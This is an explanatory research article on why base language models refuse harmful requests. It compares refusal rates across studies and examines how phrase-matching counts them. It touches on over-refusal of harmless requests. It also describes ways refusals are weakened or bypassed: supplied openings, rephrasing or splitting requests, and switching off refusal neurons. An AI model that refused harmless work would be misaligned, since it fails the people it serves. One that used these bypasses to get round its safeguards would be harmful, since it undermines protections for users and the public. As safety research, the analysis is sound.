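# Why base language models refuse requests: common web phrasing or a learned policy

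## Base models, chat models and the question about their refusals

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained in conversation or safety. The models behind products such as ChatGPT have had that later training, which developers use partly to teach them to refuse some requests. Some base models also refuse, although nobody set out to teach them to. When asked for help with a crime, they sometimes produce a sentence like "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". The simplest proposed explanation is that such sentences are common on the internet, so a model trained to predict internet text will produce them. Competing explanations are that the training data contains chatbot text, that the model is predicting how an assistant would be likely to answer, or that a mechanism for refusing harmful requests forms before chat training begins.

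### From base model to chat model

Base models and chat models both start with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the beginning of a passage and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this process as taking weeks or months, using billions or trillions of examples, and producing the base model.

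Nothing in the procedure marks a question as something to answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) partly attributes the untruthful and toxic outputs of GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, to the fact that it was trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do safely what a user asks. OpenAI's remedy became standard. Hired workers wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's outputs from better to worse. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its scores as a reward while training GPT-3 further. A chat model is a base model that has gone through this kind of training, follows instructions and usually refuses harmful ones.

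The later stage of training is much smaller than the first. OpenAI put it at less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. OpenAI did not include refusal among those abilities and listed it in the same post as an open research problem, since models would have to learn to refuse certain instructions and nobody knew how to make them do so reliably.

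The distinction between base and chat models has since become less clear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on another 100 billion. The developers deliberately included instruction data (requests together with good answers) and worked-out reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the models for the chat stage. They still release the result as a base model. Refusals by a 2025 base model may therefore be unsurprising, depending on what was in its training text.

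### Why a base model needs a prompt template

A base model given a request with no surrounding text may not answer it. Fortune (2022) wrote that GPT-3 might respond to "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" by writing similar phrases. This is a sensible prediction, since such a line could well come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise.

A prompt template solves the problem by surrounding the request with fixed text that makes an answer the most likely continuation. The simplest template puts "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" after it, so the prompt looks like a transcript that stops where the assistant's reply should start.

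In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models for refusal and had to find a suitable chat template for each. (The number before "B" in a model's name gives its weights in billions.) To their surprise, Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with the unchanged format of its own chat version. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense in its chat format, so they relabelled the second speaker from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1 7B, Meta's first LLaMA model, they used the format of Vicuna, a chat model built on top of it, but cut the introductory lines describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, because those lines could have caused the base model to refuse.

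In all of these experiments, the base model continues text that combines a request with a template, and the template usually contains the word "assistant".

### A refusal as a probable continuation

In an invented example, a prompt has the label "User:", the question "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?", and then the label "Assistant:". For simplicity, every word is one token. The model gives "I" a probability of 0.40 as the next word, "You" 0.25, "First" 0.10, and thousands of other words a combined 0.25. If the next word is "I", the model then gives "can't" a probability of 0.50. After "I can't", it gives "help" a probability of 0.60.

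A program that always takes the most probable next word, a method called greedy decoding, will print "I can't help" every time. Kissane and colleagues used this method. The model gives the three words together a probability of only 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.12, so a program that picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities would print them about one time in eight. Greedy decoding produces the refusal because each word in it is more probable than any other single word at that step, even if its probability is below one half. The network has no separate mechanism for switching from predicting to refusing, and the same calculation produces an answer about locksmiths if "You" is the most probable first word.

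Each word in a reply depends on the words before it, so the opening strongly affects the rest. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole reply as the probability of the opening given the prompt, multiplied by the probability of the rest given the prompt and that opening. They then supplied various openings by hand for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model to continue. Their test set, XSTest, has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones in similar language. After "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse both kinds, including a harmless question about stopping a Python program. After a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", its refusals were much more selective, close to those of the chat versions of Olmo 3. When the opening was just "Okay" and a comma, 42.4% of the replies to unsafe requests contained harmful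 content, compared with 0.2% when the full stop and line breaks came before "Okay".

### The older assumption and four explanations

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average. Until then, most researchers thought refusal came only from fine-tuning, the later and smaller stages of training. Kissane and colleagues quote an earlier statement that refusal is "a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training". This was a natural view, since the web was not obviously full of assistants refusing harmful requests. In a later note, Kissane and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues, whose paper from the same year already included figures for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Its author confirmed to them that these figures showed the base models refusing.

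Four explanations are now in play:

- Common web phrasing. People write "Sorry, I can't help with that" so often, on forums and elsewhere, that it is a likely reply to almost any request; the idea took hold through a remark in the discussion beneath *Base LLMs refuse too*.
- Chatbot text and curated data. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 the web has filled with chatbot output, refusals included, and some developers also add or filter training text in ways that favour refusal.
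- Prediction of how an assistant would answer. The template announces an assistant, assistants in the training text tend to decline harmful requests, and the model continues accordingly.
- A refusal mechanism built in pretraining. The model forms an internal link between harm in a request and a refusal in the reply, and chat training strengthens that link without having to create it.

Chatbot text and curated data are hard to rule out as the source of any recent base model's refusals. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares OpenAI's older davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of their fallout, because newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have learned from the outputs of other language models. Some curation is openly documented. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning web texts classed as significantly harmful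 into pretraining dialogues in which an assistant declines a user's request and explains why.

These explanations do not all address the same question. Web phrasing and chatbot text concern where the refusals came from. The built-in mechanism concerns what the network now contains, and it could be true whichever text the model learned from. Prediction of an assistant falls somewhere between, because it describes what the model has learned (a character and its habits) but not whether the character came from novels, customer-service pages or copied ChatGPT replies. An experiment can therefore count against one explanation without weakening two others.

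### What would count as a learned policy

People who doubt the web-phrasing explanation often say that base models have learned a policy of refusing. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that OpenAI's method draws on, a policy is any rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and OpenAI refers to GPT-3 itself as a policy during training. Every language model is a policy in that sense, so the claim adds no information.

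In a stricter sense that can be tested, a base model has a learned policy of refusal if its refusals depend on the harm in the request, hold across different wordings and speakers, and come from an internal mechanism that researchers can find.

The easiest condition to check is whether refusals depend on harm. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) pairs the request "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that reacts to the word "shoot" will refuse both. Selectivity measures how much more often a model refuses harmful requests than harmless ones. A refusal phrase that is merely common on the web should follow both kinds of request at similar rates, unless the harmful requests resemble questions that people on the web decline to answer.

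A refusal holds across wordings and speakers if it survives a paraphrase of the request, a new template, or a different name in front of the reply. If a model refuses after "Assistant:" but gives the instructions after "Bob:", it has learned something about assistants. The Olmo 3 result with the two forms of "Okay" looks like a failure to meet this condition. But base models should not have to meet a higher standard than chat models can, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs from models with safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. It makes more sense to treat the condition as a matter of degree and compare the base model with its own chat version.

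To test the condition about mechanism, researchers look inside the network for a part of the computation whose removal stops the refusals and whose activation causes them. In *SafeEvo*, for instance, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three base models for small sets of artificial neurons that carry refusal. With such a set switched off, the models refused at most 0.63% of the harmful requests in one standard test, and they complied with many more of them than when the researchers switched off the same number of neurons at random. A result like this cannot settle the matter on its own. A network that answered everything with the same apology would also have neurons for producing it, and a good search would find them, so researchers must also show that the mechanism responds to harm.

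### Why prediction and policy are not opposites

A base model that only predicts the next token could still have a policy, because following a rule is often the best way to predict.

Next-token prediction alone pushes a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones if only the harmful ones are refused in its training text. Suppose the text contains 100 requests, of which ten are harmful and refused, and ninety are harmless and answered. The pretraining loss on each response is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that has learned only how common refusals are will predict one with probability 0.1 after every request, so its average loss is −(0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9), or about 0.33. A model that can tell the two kinds of request apart can bring its average loss close to zero.

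If the people in the text had instead declined because they did not know the answer, leaving the difficult questions unanswered, the same penalty would favour a model that detects difficulty. Such a model might well refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and it would refuse to explain a hard theorem for the same reason. Its refusals would also follow a rule, but one unrelated to harm.

Wang and colleagues showed by experiment that training a model to predict text can tie a way of reasoning to an arbitrary word. In the midtraining data of Olmo 3, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a 10-billion-token sample of those data, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained from the same starting point on unedited data. When the reply was made to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and "Chicken",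 the edited model solved 37.2% of a standard set of mathematics problems, while the unedited model solved 2.4%. This experiment was about mathematics, and their evidence on refusal is less direct. After "I'm sorry", the model's internal states moved closer to those that refusal texts in the training data produce.

The kind of refusal in the training text also matters. Kim and Kim split the example answers used in safety training into the stock sentence that declines and the reasons that follow it. Training on the stock sentences made models rely on superficial cues and refuse harmless requests. Training on the reasons alone reduced those mistakes at a comparable level of safety. They studied fine-tuning, so the result applies to pretraining only by analogy, but it bears directly on the web-phrasing explanation. If a base model saw mostly bare apologies in pretraining, one would expect it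 to refuse harmless requests too. Selective refusals would suggest that the pretraining text linked refusing to harm. The dispute is over what base models learned about refusing and which text they learned it from.

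## How often base models refuse, and how refusals are counted

The 48% figure comes from a small experiment in *Base LLMs refuse too*. Kissane and colleagues gave three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) the same 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They used greedy decoding and a template suited to each model, and they ran the same test on a chat version of each (Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, Gemma 2 9B IT and Vicuna 7B v1.1). A program counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

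On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, which came from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. Chat training nearly doubled the refusal rate for harmful requests, to 90%, and left the rate for harmless ones at 3%. The base models therefore refused harmful requests 16 times as often as harmless ones, and the chat models 30 times as often.

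Many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma read much like a chat model's. LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the harmful requests, but more bluntly.

The experiment covers three models and 100 harmful requests. With so few requests, chance alone can move a model's refusal rate by about ten points in either direction. Kissane and colleagues advise against relying on the exact rates because small changes to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output. They expected their program to miss some refusals, especially from base models, and checked replies by hand.

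### Later measurements

Du, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of 520, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The base model refused 21% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, while its chat version refused 98% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. They also tested two of the chat models from the 2024 experiment. Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat refused 85% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, and Gemma 2 9B IT refused 98% and 2%. These rates fit the earlier averages well.

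Other figures come from papers on different subjects that used base models for comparison. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to make unsafe models refuse more often. Before any changes, Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.5% of AdvBench requests and Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9%. Yu and colleagues tested three base models on harmful requests from BeaverTails, another public set, before switching off any neurons, and found refusal rates from 15.6% to 48.0%. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three base models. Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5%, Llama-3.1-8B 47.5% and Ministral-3-8B 29.5%. Their chat versions refused 100%, 96% and 85.5%, respectively.

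| Base model | Harmful requests | Refused | Harmless requests refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B (average) | JailbreakBench, 100 | 48% | 3% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench, 100 | 21% | 1% (Alpaca) | Du and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench, 520 | 17.5% | – | Chawla and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench, 100 | 30% | 10% (JailbreakBench) | Chawla and colleagues |
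| Llama-3.1-8B | GuidedBench, 200 | 47.5% | – | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 48.0% | 0.8% (XSTest) | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 35.2% | 5.2% (XSTest) | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | BeaverTails | 15.6% | – | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AdvBench, 520 | 91.9% | – | Chawla and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-8B | GuidedBench, 200 | 29.5% | – | Peng and colleagues |
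| Qwen3.5-9B | GuidedBench, 200 | 97.5% | – | Peng and colleagues |

Two recent Qwen base models refuse blunt harmful requests almost as reliably as a chat model. The content of their training text is a more likely cause than recency alone, since Ministral-3-8B is also new and has one of the lowest refusal rates in the table. A later section discusses the role of training text.

### Why one model gets such different figures

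Llama-3.1-8B appears four times in the table, with refusal rates from 17.5% to 47.5%. The weights are the same each time, so the spread must come from differences in how people tested the model.

The choice of requests affects the refusal rate most, judging by the results of Chawla and colleagues, who changed the test set and kept everything else fixed. Llama-3.1-8B refused 30% of JailbreakBench, 17.5% of AdvBench and 10.9% of Sorry-Bench, a set of 440 requests balanced across categories of harm. It refused only five (8.1%) of 62 HarmBench requests that place the harm in a professional context. Qwen3-8B-Base varied even more. It refused 91.9% of AdvBench, which would have made it look safe if that were the only test, but only 39.5% of Sorry-Bench and 16.1% of WildJailbreak, whose requests spread the harmful part over several sentences of framing.

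The two AdvBench refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, however, are similar, at 21% of 100 requests and 17.5% of 520. The true rate could plausibly be between about 13% and 29% for the first and between about 14% and 21% for the second, so chance alone could explain the gap. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the two teams used different templates and phrase lists, although the effects of those differences could have cancelled out.

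Templates can have large effects. Du and colleagues picked the template that gave the best output for each base model, placing "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" after it. Chawla and colleagues used "Q:" and "A:", which mention no assistant and could just as well come from a list of frequently asked questions. In a check reported in the discussion beneath *Base LLMs refuse too*, adding two introductory sentences about a helpful assistant raised the refusal rate of an older model, Pythia 12B, from 13% to 100%. But extra text does not always raise the rate. When Chawla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a safety instruction, its refusal rate on AdvBench and the standard HarmBench requests together went from 16.9% to 14.3%, a drop small enough to be chance.

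The method of picking tokens also changes the count. Kissane and colleagues always took the most probable token, whereas Chawla and colleagues drew tokens at random with a temperature of 0.7. Temperature adjusts the model's probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling them to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the likelier tokens.

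Suppose a model can open a reply in only two ways, with a refusal (probability 0.4) or an answer (probability 0.6). With greedy decoding, it always answers. At a temperature of 0.7, it refuses with probability 0.4^(1/0.7) ÷ (0.4^(1/0.7) + 0.6^(1/0.7)), or about 0.36. Over 100 such requests, its refusal rate would be 0% with greedy decoding and about 36% with sampling at that temperature. If the probabilities were swapped, the rates would be 100% and about 64%. Greedy decoding turns a slight preference into a uniform result, so when a base model is almost evenly split between refusing and answering, its measured refusal rate can fall almost anywhere between 0% and 100%.

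Random sampling also makes a refusal rate hard to reproduce. Chawla and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on 855 harmless requests that sound alarming. It refused 11.0% of them in one run and 15.1% in the other, which they attribute to separate sampling.

### What phrase matching gets wrong

Matching phrases takes little compute and gives the same result every time for the same replies. It works tolerably on chat models, which tend to refuse in a few stock sentences. It is less reliable on base models because the wording of their refusals varies more.

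Du and colleagues publish their full list of refusal phrases. Most are predictable ("I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As a language model"), but the list also includes "I don't" and "I am not", which can open replies that refuse nothing. "I don't think this is hard, just start by removing the cover" would count as a refusal, and so would "I am not a chemist, but the usual method is this". An honest "I don't know" would count too, though it has nothing to do with harm. The program also misses clear refusals that don't open with a listed phrase, such as "That would be a crime and you should leave her alone".

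Chawla and colleagues used a looser rule. Their program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 22 phrases, including the single words "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". A reply that gives full instructions for picking a lock and then warns that burglary is illegal would therefore count as a refusal. They also found that some models produce a refusal phrase and then continue with the harmful content. A rule that checks only the opening would also wrongly count those replies as refusals.

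On JailbreakBench, 30 of Llama-3.1-8B's 100 replies to harmful requests contained a listed phrase and were counted as refusals. But Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged only 11 of the 100 replies safe, so it must have judged at least 19 of the 30 counted refusals unsafe. Llama Guard 3 may be too strict, but the 30% refusal rate in the table is probably too high, and the true rate might be closer to 10%.

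Counting refusals by matching phrases can also miss them, and this error can be larger. In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues let Llama's chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, influence the first few tokens of the base model's replies. A classifier then judged 99.6% of the replies to AdvBench to be harmless, but only 7.1% contained a listed phrase. The researchers attribute the gap to polite refusals that fall outside their list. One reason may be that the list includes "I cannot" but not "I can't". Du and colleagues quote the same chat model as replying "I can't fulfill that request". If it usually opens this way, the missing contraction could cause the count to miss most of its refusals. The count could also miss some of the base model's own refusals, in which case 17.5% is too low for AdvBench even though 30% is too high for JailbreakBench.

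### Harmless output and refusal

Many safety papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that produce a harmful reply, instead of counting refusals. Subtracting this rate from 100% would give a fairly close estimate of the refusal rate for a good chat model, which nearly always either helps or declines. For a base model, the result would also include harmless replies that aren't refusals, because the model can repeat the question, change the subject or write nonsense.

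Chawla and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B's replies to AdvBench with a classifier that agrees with human testers about 93% of the time. It judged 52.5% of the replies harmless, but only 17.5% contained a listed refusal phrase, so at least 35% were harmless without containing one. The researchers attribute this to incoherent or repetitive text. They do not say how many of those replies were incoherent, so some may have been refusals with other wording.

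The same caution applies to two papers about making base models safer. *Safety Pretraining* measures how often models complete unsafe prompts, and reports rates of 44% for an ordinary base model and 11% for a safety-pretrained one. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a harmful completion rate of only 9.89% for an ordinary base model with no safety treatment. The two tests differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models. The 9.89% figure also doesn't measure how often the model refused. An untreated model clearly didn't refuse all the remaining prompts, and it may have refused none of them.

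An accurate count of refusals would need to separate replies that decline, replies that help, and replies that do neither. A person or a capable classifier would have to check each full reply, because a base model may apologise in its first sentence and comply in its second.

### What the errors cannot explain

The errors of phrase matching follow a simple formula that limits how much they can distort the refusal count, so they don't show that the refusals are an artefact of bad counting.

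Let *r* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that match the list, and *f* the share of other replies that match it by accident. The measured rate is then

*m* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

If a hypothetical model refuses 30% of harmful requests, and the list matches 60% of its refusals and 5% of its other replies, the measured rate is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 21.5%. Du and colleagues measured 21% for Llama-3.1-8B, which would therefore be compatible with a true rate of about 30%, but also with many other rates.

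The gap between harmful and harmless requests is much sturdier. If the list makes the same errors on both kinds of request, the formula gives

measured gap = (*s* − *f*) × true gap.

Since *s* − *f* can never be more than 1, phrase matching can shrink the gap but not widen it. Du and colleagues counted 21 refusals after 100 harmful requests and one after 100 harmless requests, a gap of 20 points, so the true gap would be at least 20 points, give or take chance variation. If harmfulness made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

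The measured refusal rate on harmless requests also sets an upper limit on accidental matches. As long as the list matches refusals more often than other replies, that rate cannot be lower than *f*. It was 1% in the test by Du and colleagues. Phrases like "I don't" and "I am not" are a flaw in the list, but they opened at most about one in 100 replies to everyday instructions.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the errors are the same for both kinds of request. They surely differ with the list used by Chawla and colleagues, because a reply about burglary is more likely to contain "illegal" than a reply about gardening. Even an opening like "I don't know" may be more common after harmful requests, because the AdvBench requests are for instructions that few people could give, whereas Alpaca is full of tasks that anyone could attempt, such as writing a short poem. Some of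 the measured gap could therefore come from the form or difficulty of the requests rather than their harm.

Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest, make for a fairer comparison. Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B refused 0.8% of them and Qwen-2.5-7B 5.2%, while the same base models refused 48.0% and 35.2% of the harmful requests in BeaverTails. The comparison is imperfect because the harmful and harmless requests come from different sets, but the gap makes it hard to believe that these models simply react to alarming words. In the least selective result in the table, which Chawla and colleagues obtained on JailbreakBench with the loosest phrase list, the base model's replies still matched the list three times as often for harmful requests as for harmless ones (30% against 10%).

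Exact refusal rates are not very reliable, and a statement such as "base models refuse half of all harmful requests" is meaningful only if it specifies the model, test set and template. Even so, many base models from several developers refuse some harmful requests before any chat training, and they refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones.

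## The view that common web phrasing explains the refusals

If the web-phrasing explanation is right, a base model can refuse requests just because its training text contains many examples of people turning them down. It doesn't need hidden safety training or a notion of harm.

### A best guess in a comment

This explanation began as a comment by Arthur Conmy beneath *Base LLMs refuse too*, which he wrote with three others and whose experiments he advised on. His "current best guess" is that base models refuse so much because the wording "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" is, he believes, extremely common on the internet. He credits a Twitter conversation with Achyuta Rajaram. The comment is collected in *All of Arthur Conmy's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Another participant wondered whether the internet contains many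 more explicit refusals than real life does.

The comment's only evidence is that the guess fits LLaMA 1 7B's frequent claims of incompetence, which the next section examines. It gives no count of how often the sentence occurs and reports no experiment to test the idea.

Someone who writes "I don't know how to", as in the second half of the quoted sentence, is declining out of ignorance, and would do so as readily in reply to a question about tax law as to one about explosives. Taken literally, the guess therefore does not involve harm. It explains why a base model might refuse at all, but not why it would refuse some requests and answer others.

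### How a common sentence could become a reply

Conmy does not explain how a common sentence leads a model to refuse, but the steps are easy to reconstruct. Pretraining text contains many requests followed by replies, in forum threads, customer-support pages, interviews and the dialogue of novels. Some of the replies are refusals. For example, a support agent cannot discuss another customer's account, a forum member can't answer because they have never used the software, or a character in a thriller will not open the safe. The model learns from such text to assign some probability to declining after a request.

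The prompt template makes the setting more specific. A request after "User:" and a blank after "Assistant:" look like the log of a support chat, where one particular person has to reply. This could matter a good deal because people on an open forum who can't help mostly write nothing, so their inability leaves no trace in the training text. In a one-to-one exchange, the person has to write something, even if only an apology. If refusals are common anywhere in text that people wrote, it is probably in one-to-one exchanges, which the usual template resembles.

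Next, the first word of a refusal has to be more probable than the first word of any answer. Refusals have an advantage here because they begin in a few stock ways, while answers can begin with almost anything. Suppose that 20% of the replies to some kind of request are refusals, and that three quarters of those begin with "Sorry". The model would then give "Sorry" a probability of 0.15. The other 80% of replies are answers, but they are spread over thousands of opening words, and the most common, "You", has a probability of only 0.10. Greedy decoding would choose "Sorry" every time, even though 80% of the replies in the training text were answers.

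This makes the web-phrasing explanation more plausible, because refusals don't have to outnumber answers on the web for a base model to refuse constantly under greedy decoding, the method Kissane and colleagues used in their test. If the explanation is right, the same model should refuse much less often, at a rate near the 20% in the example, when a program samples its words at random in proportion to their probabilities.

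After writing "Sorry", the model still has to continue with a refusal. There is good experimental evidence only for this last step.

### What follows a refusal opening

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and had GPT-4 judge whether each output was harmful. When the models wrote the whole reply, 68.6% of Llama's outputs and 85.4% of Gemma's were harmful. When the researchers began the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, those rates fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma.

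The chat versions of the two models, with no opening supplied, produced harmful output for 0% and 2.1% of the requests. By this measure, a five-word opening reduced a base model's harmful output about as much as chat training did.

The wording of the opening made a difference. After "I apologize" alone, 14.4% of Llama's outputs and 14.1% of Gemma's were still harmful. This makes sense because a writer can apologise for a delay and then give the instructions, whereas "but I cannot" leaves little room for anything except declining. The base models had evidently learned this difference from their training text.

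Qi and colleagues call continuing a refusal in this way "a natural pattern in language" that a model should already have learned in pretraining. This is close to the web-phrasing explanation, and the result is the strongest support for it, because the models could continue a refusal without having been trained to refuse.

A model may be able to continue a refusal without being likely to start one. The probability of a refusal is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. The researchers wrote the opening themselves, which set the first factor to 1, so their experiment measures only the second. In normal use the model must also produce the opening, and the figures give an upper limit on how often these two models could have done so.

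Let *p* be the share of replies that Llama opened with a refusal of its own accord. If those replies were as harmless as the ones with the supplied opening, 2.1% of them were harmful. At most 100% of the other replies were harmful. Since 68.6% were harmful overall,

68.6 ≤ 2.1*p* + 100 × (1 − *p*),

and so *p* is at most 31.4 ÷ 97.9, or about 32%. The same sum for Gemma gives at most 14.6 ÷ 99.0, or about 15%. If refusals that the models began themselves were only as reliable as those after a bare "I apologize", the ceilings rise to 37% and 17%. The true shares could be far lower, because a reply that repeats the question or wanders off the subject is also harmless.

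Gemma 7B could finish a refusal almost without fail, but it began one after perhaps a sixth of these requests at most. Whatever it learned from web text about how refusals are worded did not make it likely to refuse.

All 330 requests were harmful, so the experiment also can't show whether the opening has the same effect on a harmless request. Evidence from another model suggests that it does. Wang and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model never refused "How can I kill a Python process?" in eight attempts with nothing added, but tended to refuse such questions when its reply began with "I'm sorry". If a supplied opening leads to a refusal whatever the request was, then whatever makes base models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones must act mainly on the choice of the first few words, which the web-phrasing explanation covers least.

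### The phrase that nobody has counted

This explanation depends on the claim that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are extremely common on the internet. Nobody appears to have published a count of refusal phrases in text from before 2022. Such a count could use Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages; C4, a cleaned extract from it; or the Pile, a public collection of text that predates ChatGPT. A first count would be easy, because a public search engine called infini-gram returns the number of times an exact phrase occurs in several large corpora, including C4 and the Pile.

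In the discussion beneath *Base LLMs refuse too*, a participant who had tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, gave an example of its refusals. Another participant replied that the result had changed their mind somewhat and asked why it happened. They had searched the Pile for such a refusal and could find none, which is the closest thing to a count available. They added that the developers' filtering of the text did not seem to have introduced any, and that they found it hard to imagine a person writing that particular response.

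This is weak evidence against the web-phrasing explanation. The commenter did not describe the search, and a search for a whole sentence would probably find nothing even if the explanation were true, because language models mostly build new sentences from familiar phrases. The sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help you blackmail your coworker" may appear nowhere in a corpus where "I'm sorry, but I can't help you" appears thousands of times. A fair search would look for short openings and allow for variations in wording.

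The remark about what people would write is a stronger objection. If Pythia's refusal didn't sound like anything a person would say, then common human phrasing is a poor explanation for it, however common other refusals may be. But the remark is one reader's impression of one reply, from a model that often produced nonsense.

Pythia is still the right kind of model to examine, because anyone can search its training text, which predates ChatGPT. A high count of refusal phrases in a newer base model's training text would be weak evidence for the explanation, since many of them could come from chatbots.

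Even for the Pile, a raw count would not settle whether common web phrasing explains the refusals. A trillion-word corpus might contain "Sorry, I can't help with that" a million times, or once per million words. If the corpus also contained 500 million requests with replies, and every occurrence of the phrase were a reply to one of them, the phrase would follow one request in 500. Pretraining would teach the model the second ratio, which would make a refusal very unlikely.

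A useful count of refusals in web text would start with requests that have replies and measure what share of the replies open by declining. It would compare that share with the share that open with the most common answer, because under greedy decoding a refusal only has to be more likely than any other opening. It would also report harmful and harmless requests separately. Phrase search alone can't do this, so researchers would need to write a program that finds requests in ordinary text and classifies what they ask for, then check a sample of its decisions by hand.

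### What a habit blind to the request would look like

Without a count, we can still test the hypothesis against the refusal rates from the previous section. Suppose a model has learned only how common refusals are, not when they occur. The template is the same every time, so the model would give "Sorry" the same probability after every request. Under greedy decoding, it would refuse every request or none. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests under greedy decoding, so something in the requests must have affected its replies.

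A defender of this view could loosen the assumption and say that the length or phrasing of a request might affect the probability of a refusal in ways unrelated to harm. The model would then refuse some requests and answer others, but its refusal rate should still be about the same for a large group of harmful requests as for a large group of harmless ones.

Comparing the odds of refusal for harmful and harmless requests measures how much refusal depends on harm. If a model refuses a share *r* of requests, the odds of a refusal are *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). At the average rates from the 2024 experiment, the odds were 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92, for harmful requests and 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or 0.031, for harmless ones. The odds were about 30 times as high for harmful requests, whereas a habit of refusing regardless of harm would make them equal.

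The ratio of the two rates is only 16, but that ratio is misleading when one of the rates is high, because no rate can exceed 100%. Odds have no upper limit, and they are also tied to the score a language model gives each possible next token. Adding a fixed amount to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by a fixed factor, so multiplying the odds by 30 requires raising the score by the natural logarithm of 30, or about 3.4.

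The same calculation is possible for every result in the previous section that includes both kinds of request:

| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Odds, harmful | Odds, harmless | Factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three models | 48% | 3% | 0.92 | 0.031 | 30 | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 1% | 0.27 | 0.010 | 26 | Du and colleagues |
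| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 10% | 0.43 | 0.11 | 3.9 | Chawla and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | 0.8% | 0.92 | 0.0081 | 114 | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2% | 5.2% | 0.54 | 0.055 | 9.9 | Yu and colleagues |

The factors vary enormously, and a few refusals more or fewer would change the larger ones a lot. The 1% from Du and colleagues comes from a single refusal. A second refusal would have cut the factor from 26 to 13, and with none it would have been infinite. A standard 95% interval for the factor runs from about 3.5, which is still well above 1, to about 200.

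The smallest factor in the table, 3.9, may be the most informative because it comes from JailbreakBench, whose harmless requests cover the same topics as its harmful ones. The factors of 30 and 26 compare harmful requests with the everyday tasks in Alpaca, so they may partly reflect differences in topic. The comparison between the factors is rough, because Chawla and colleagues also used a looser phrase list and sampled the replies at random.

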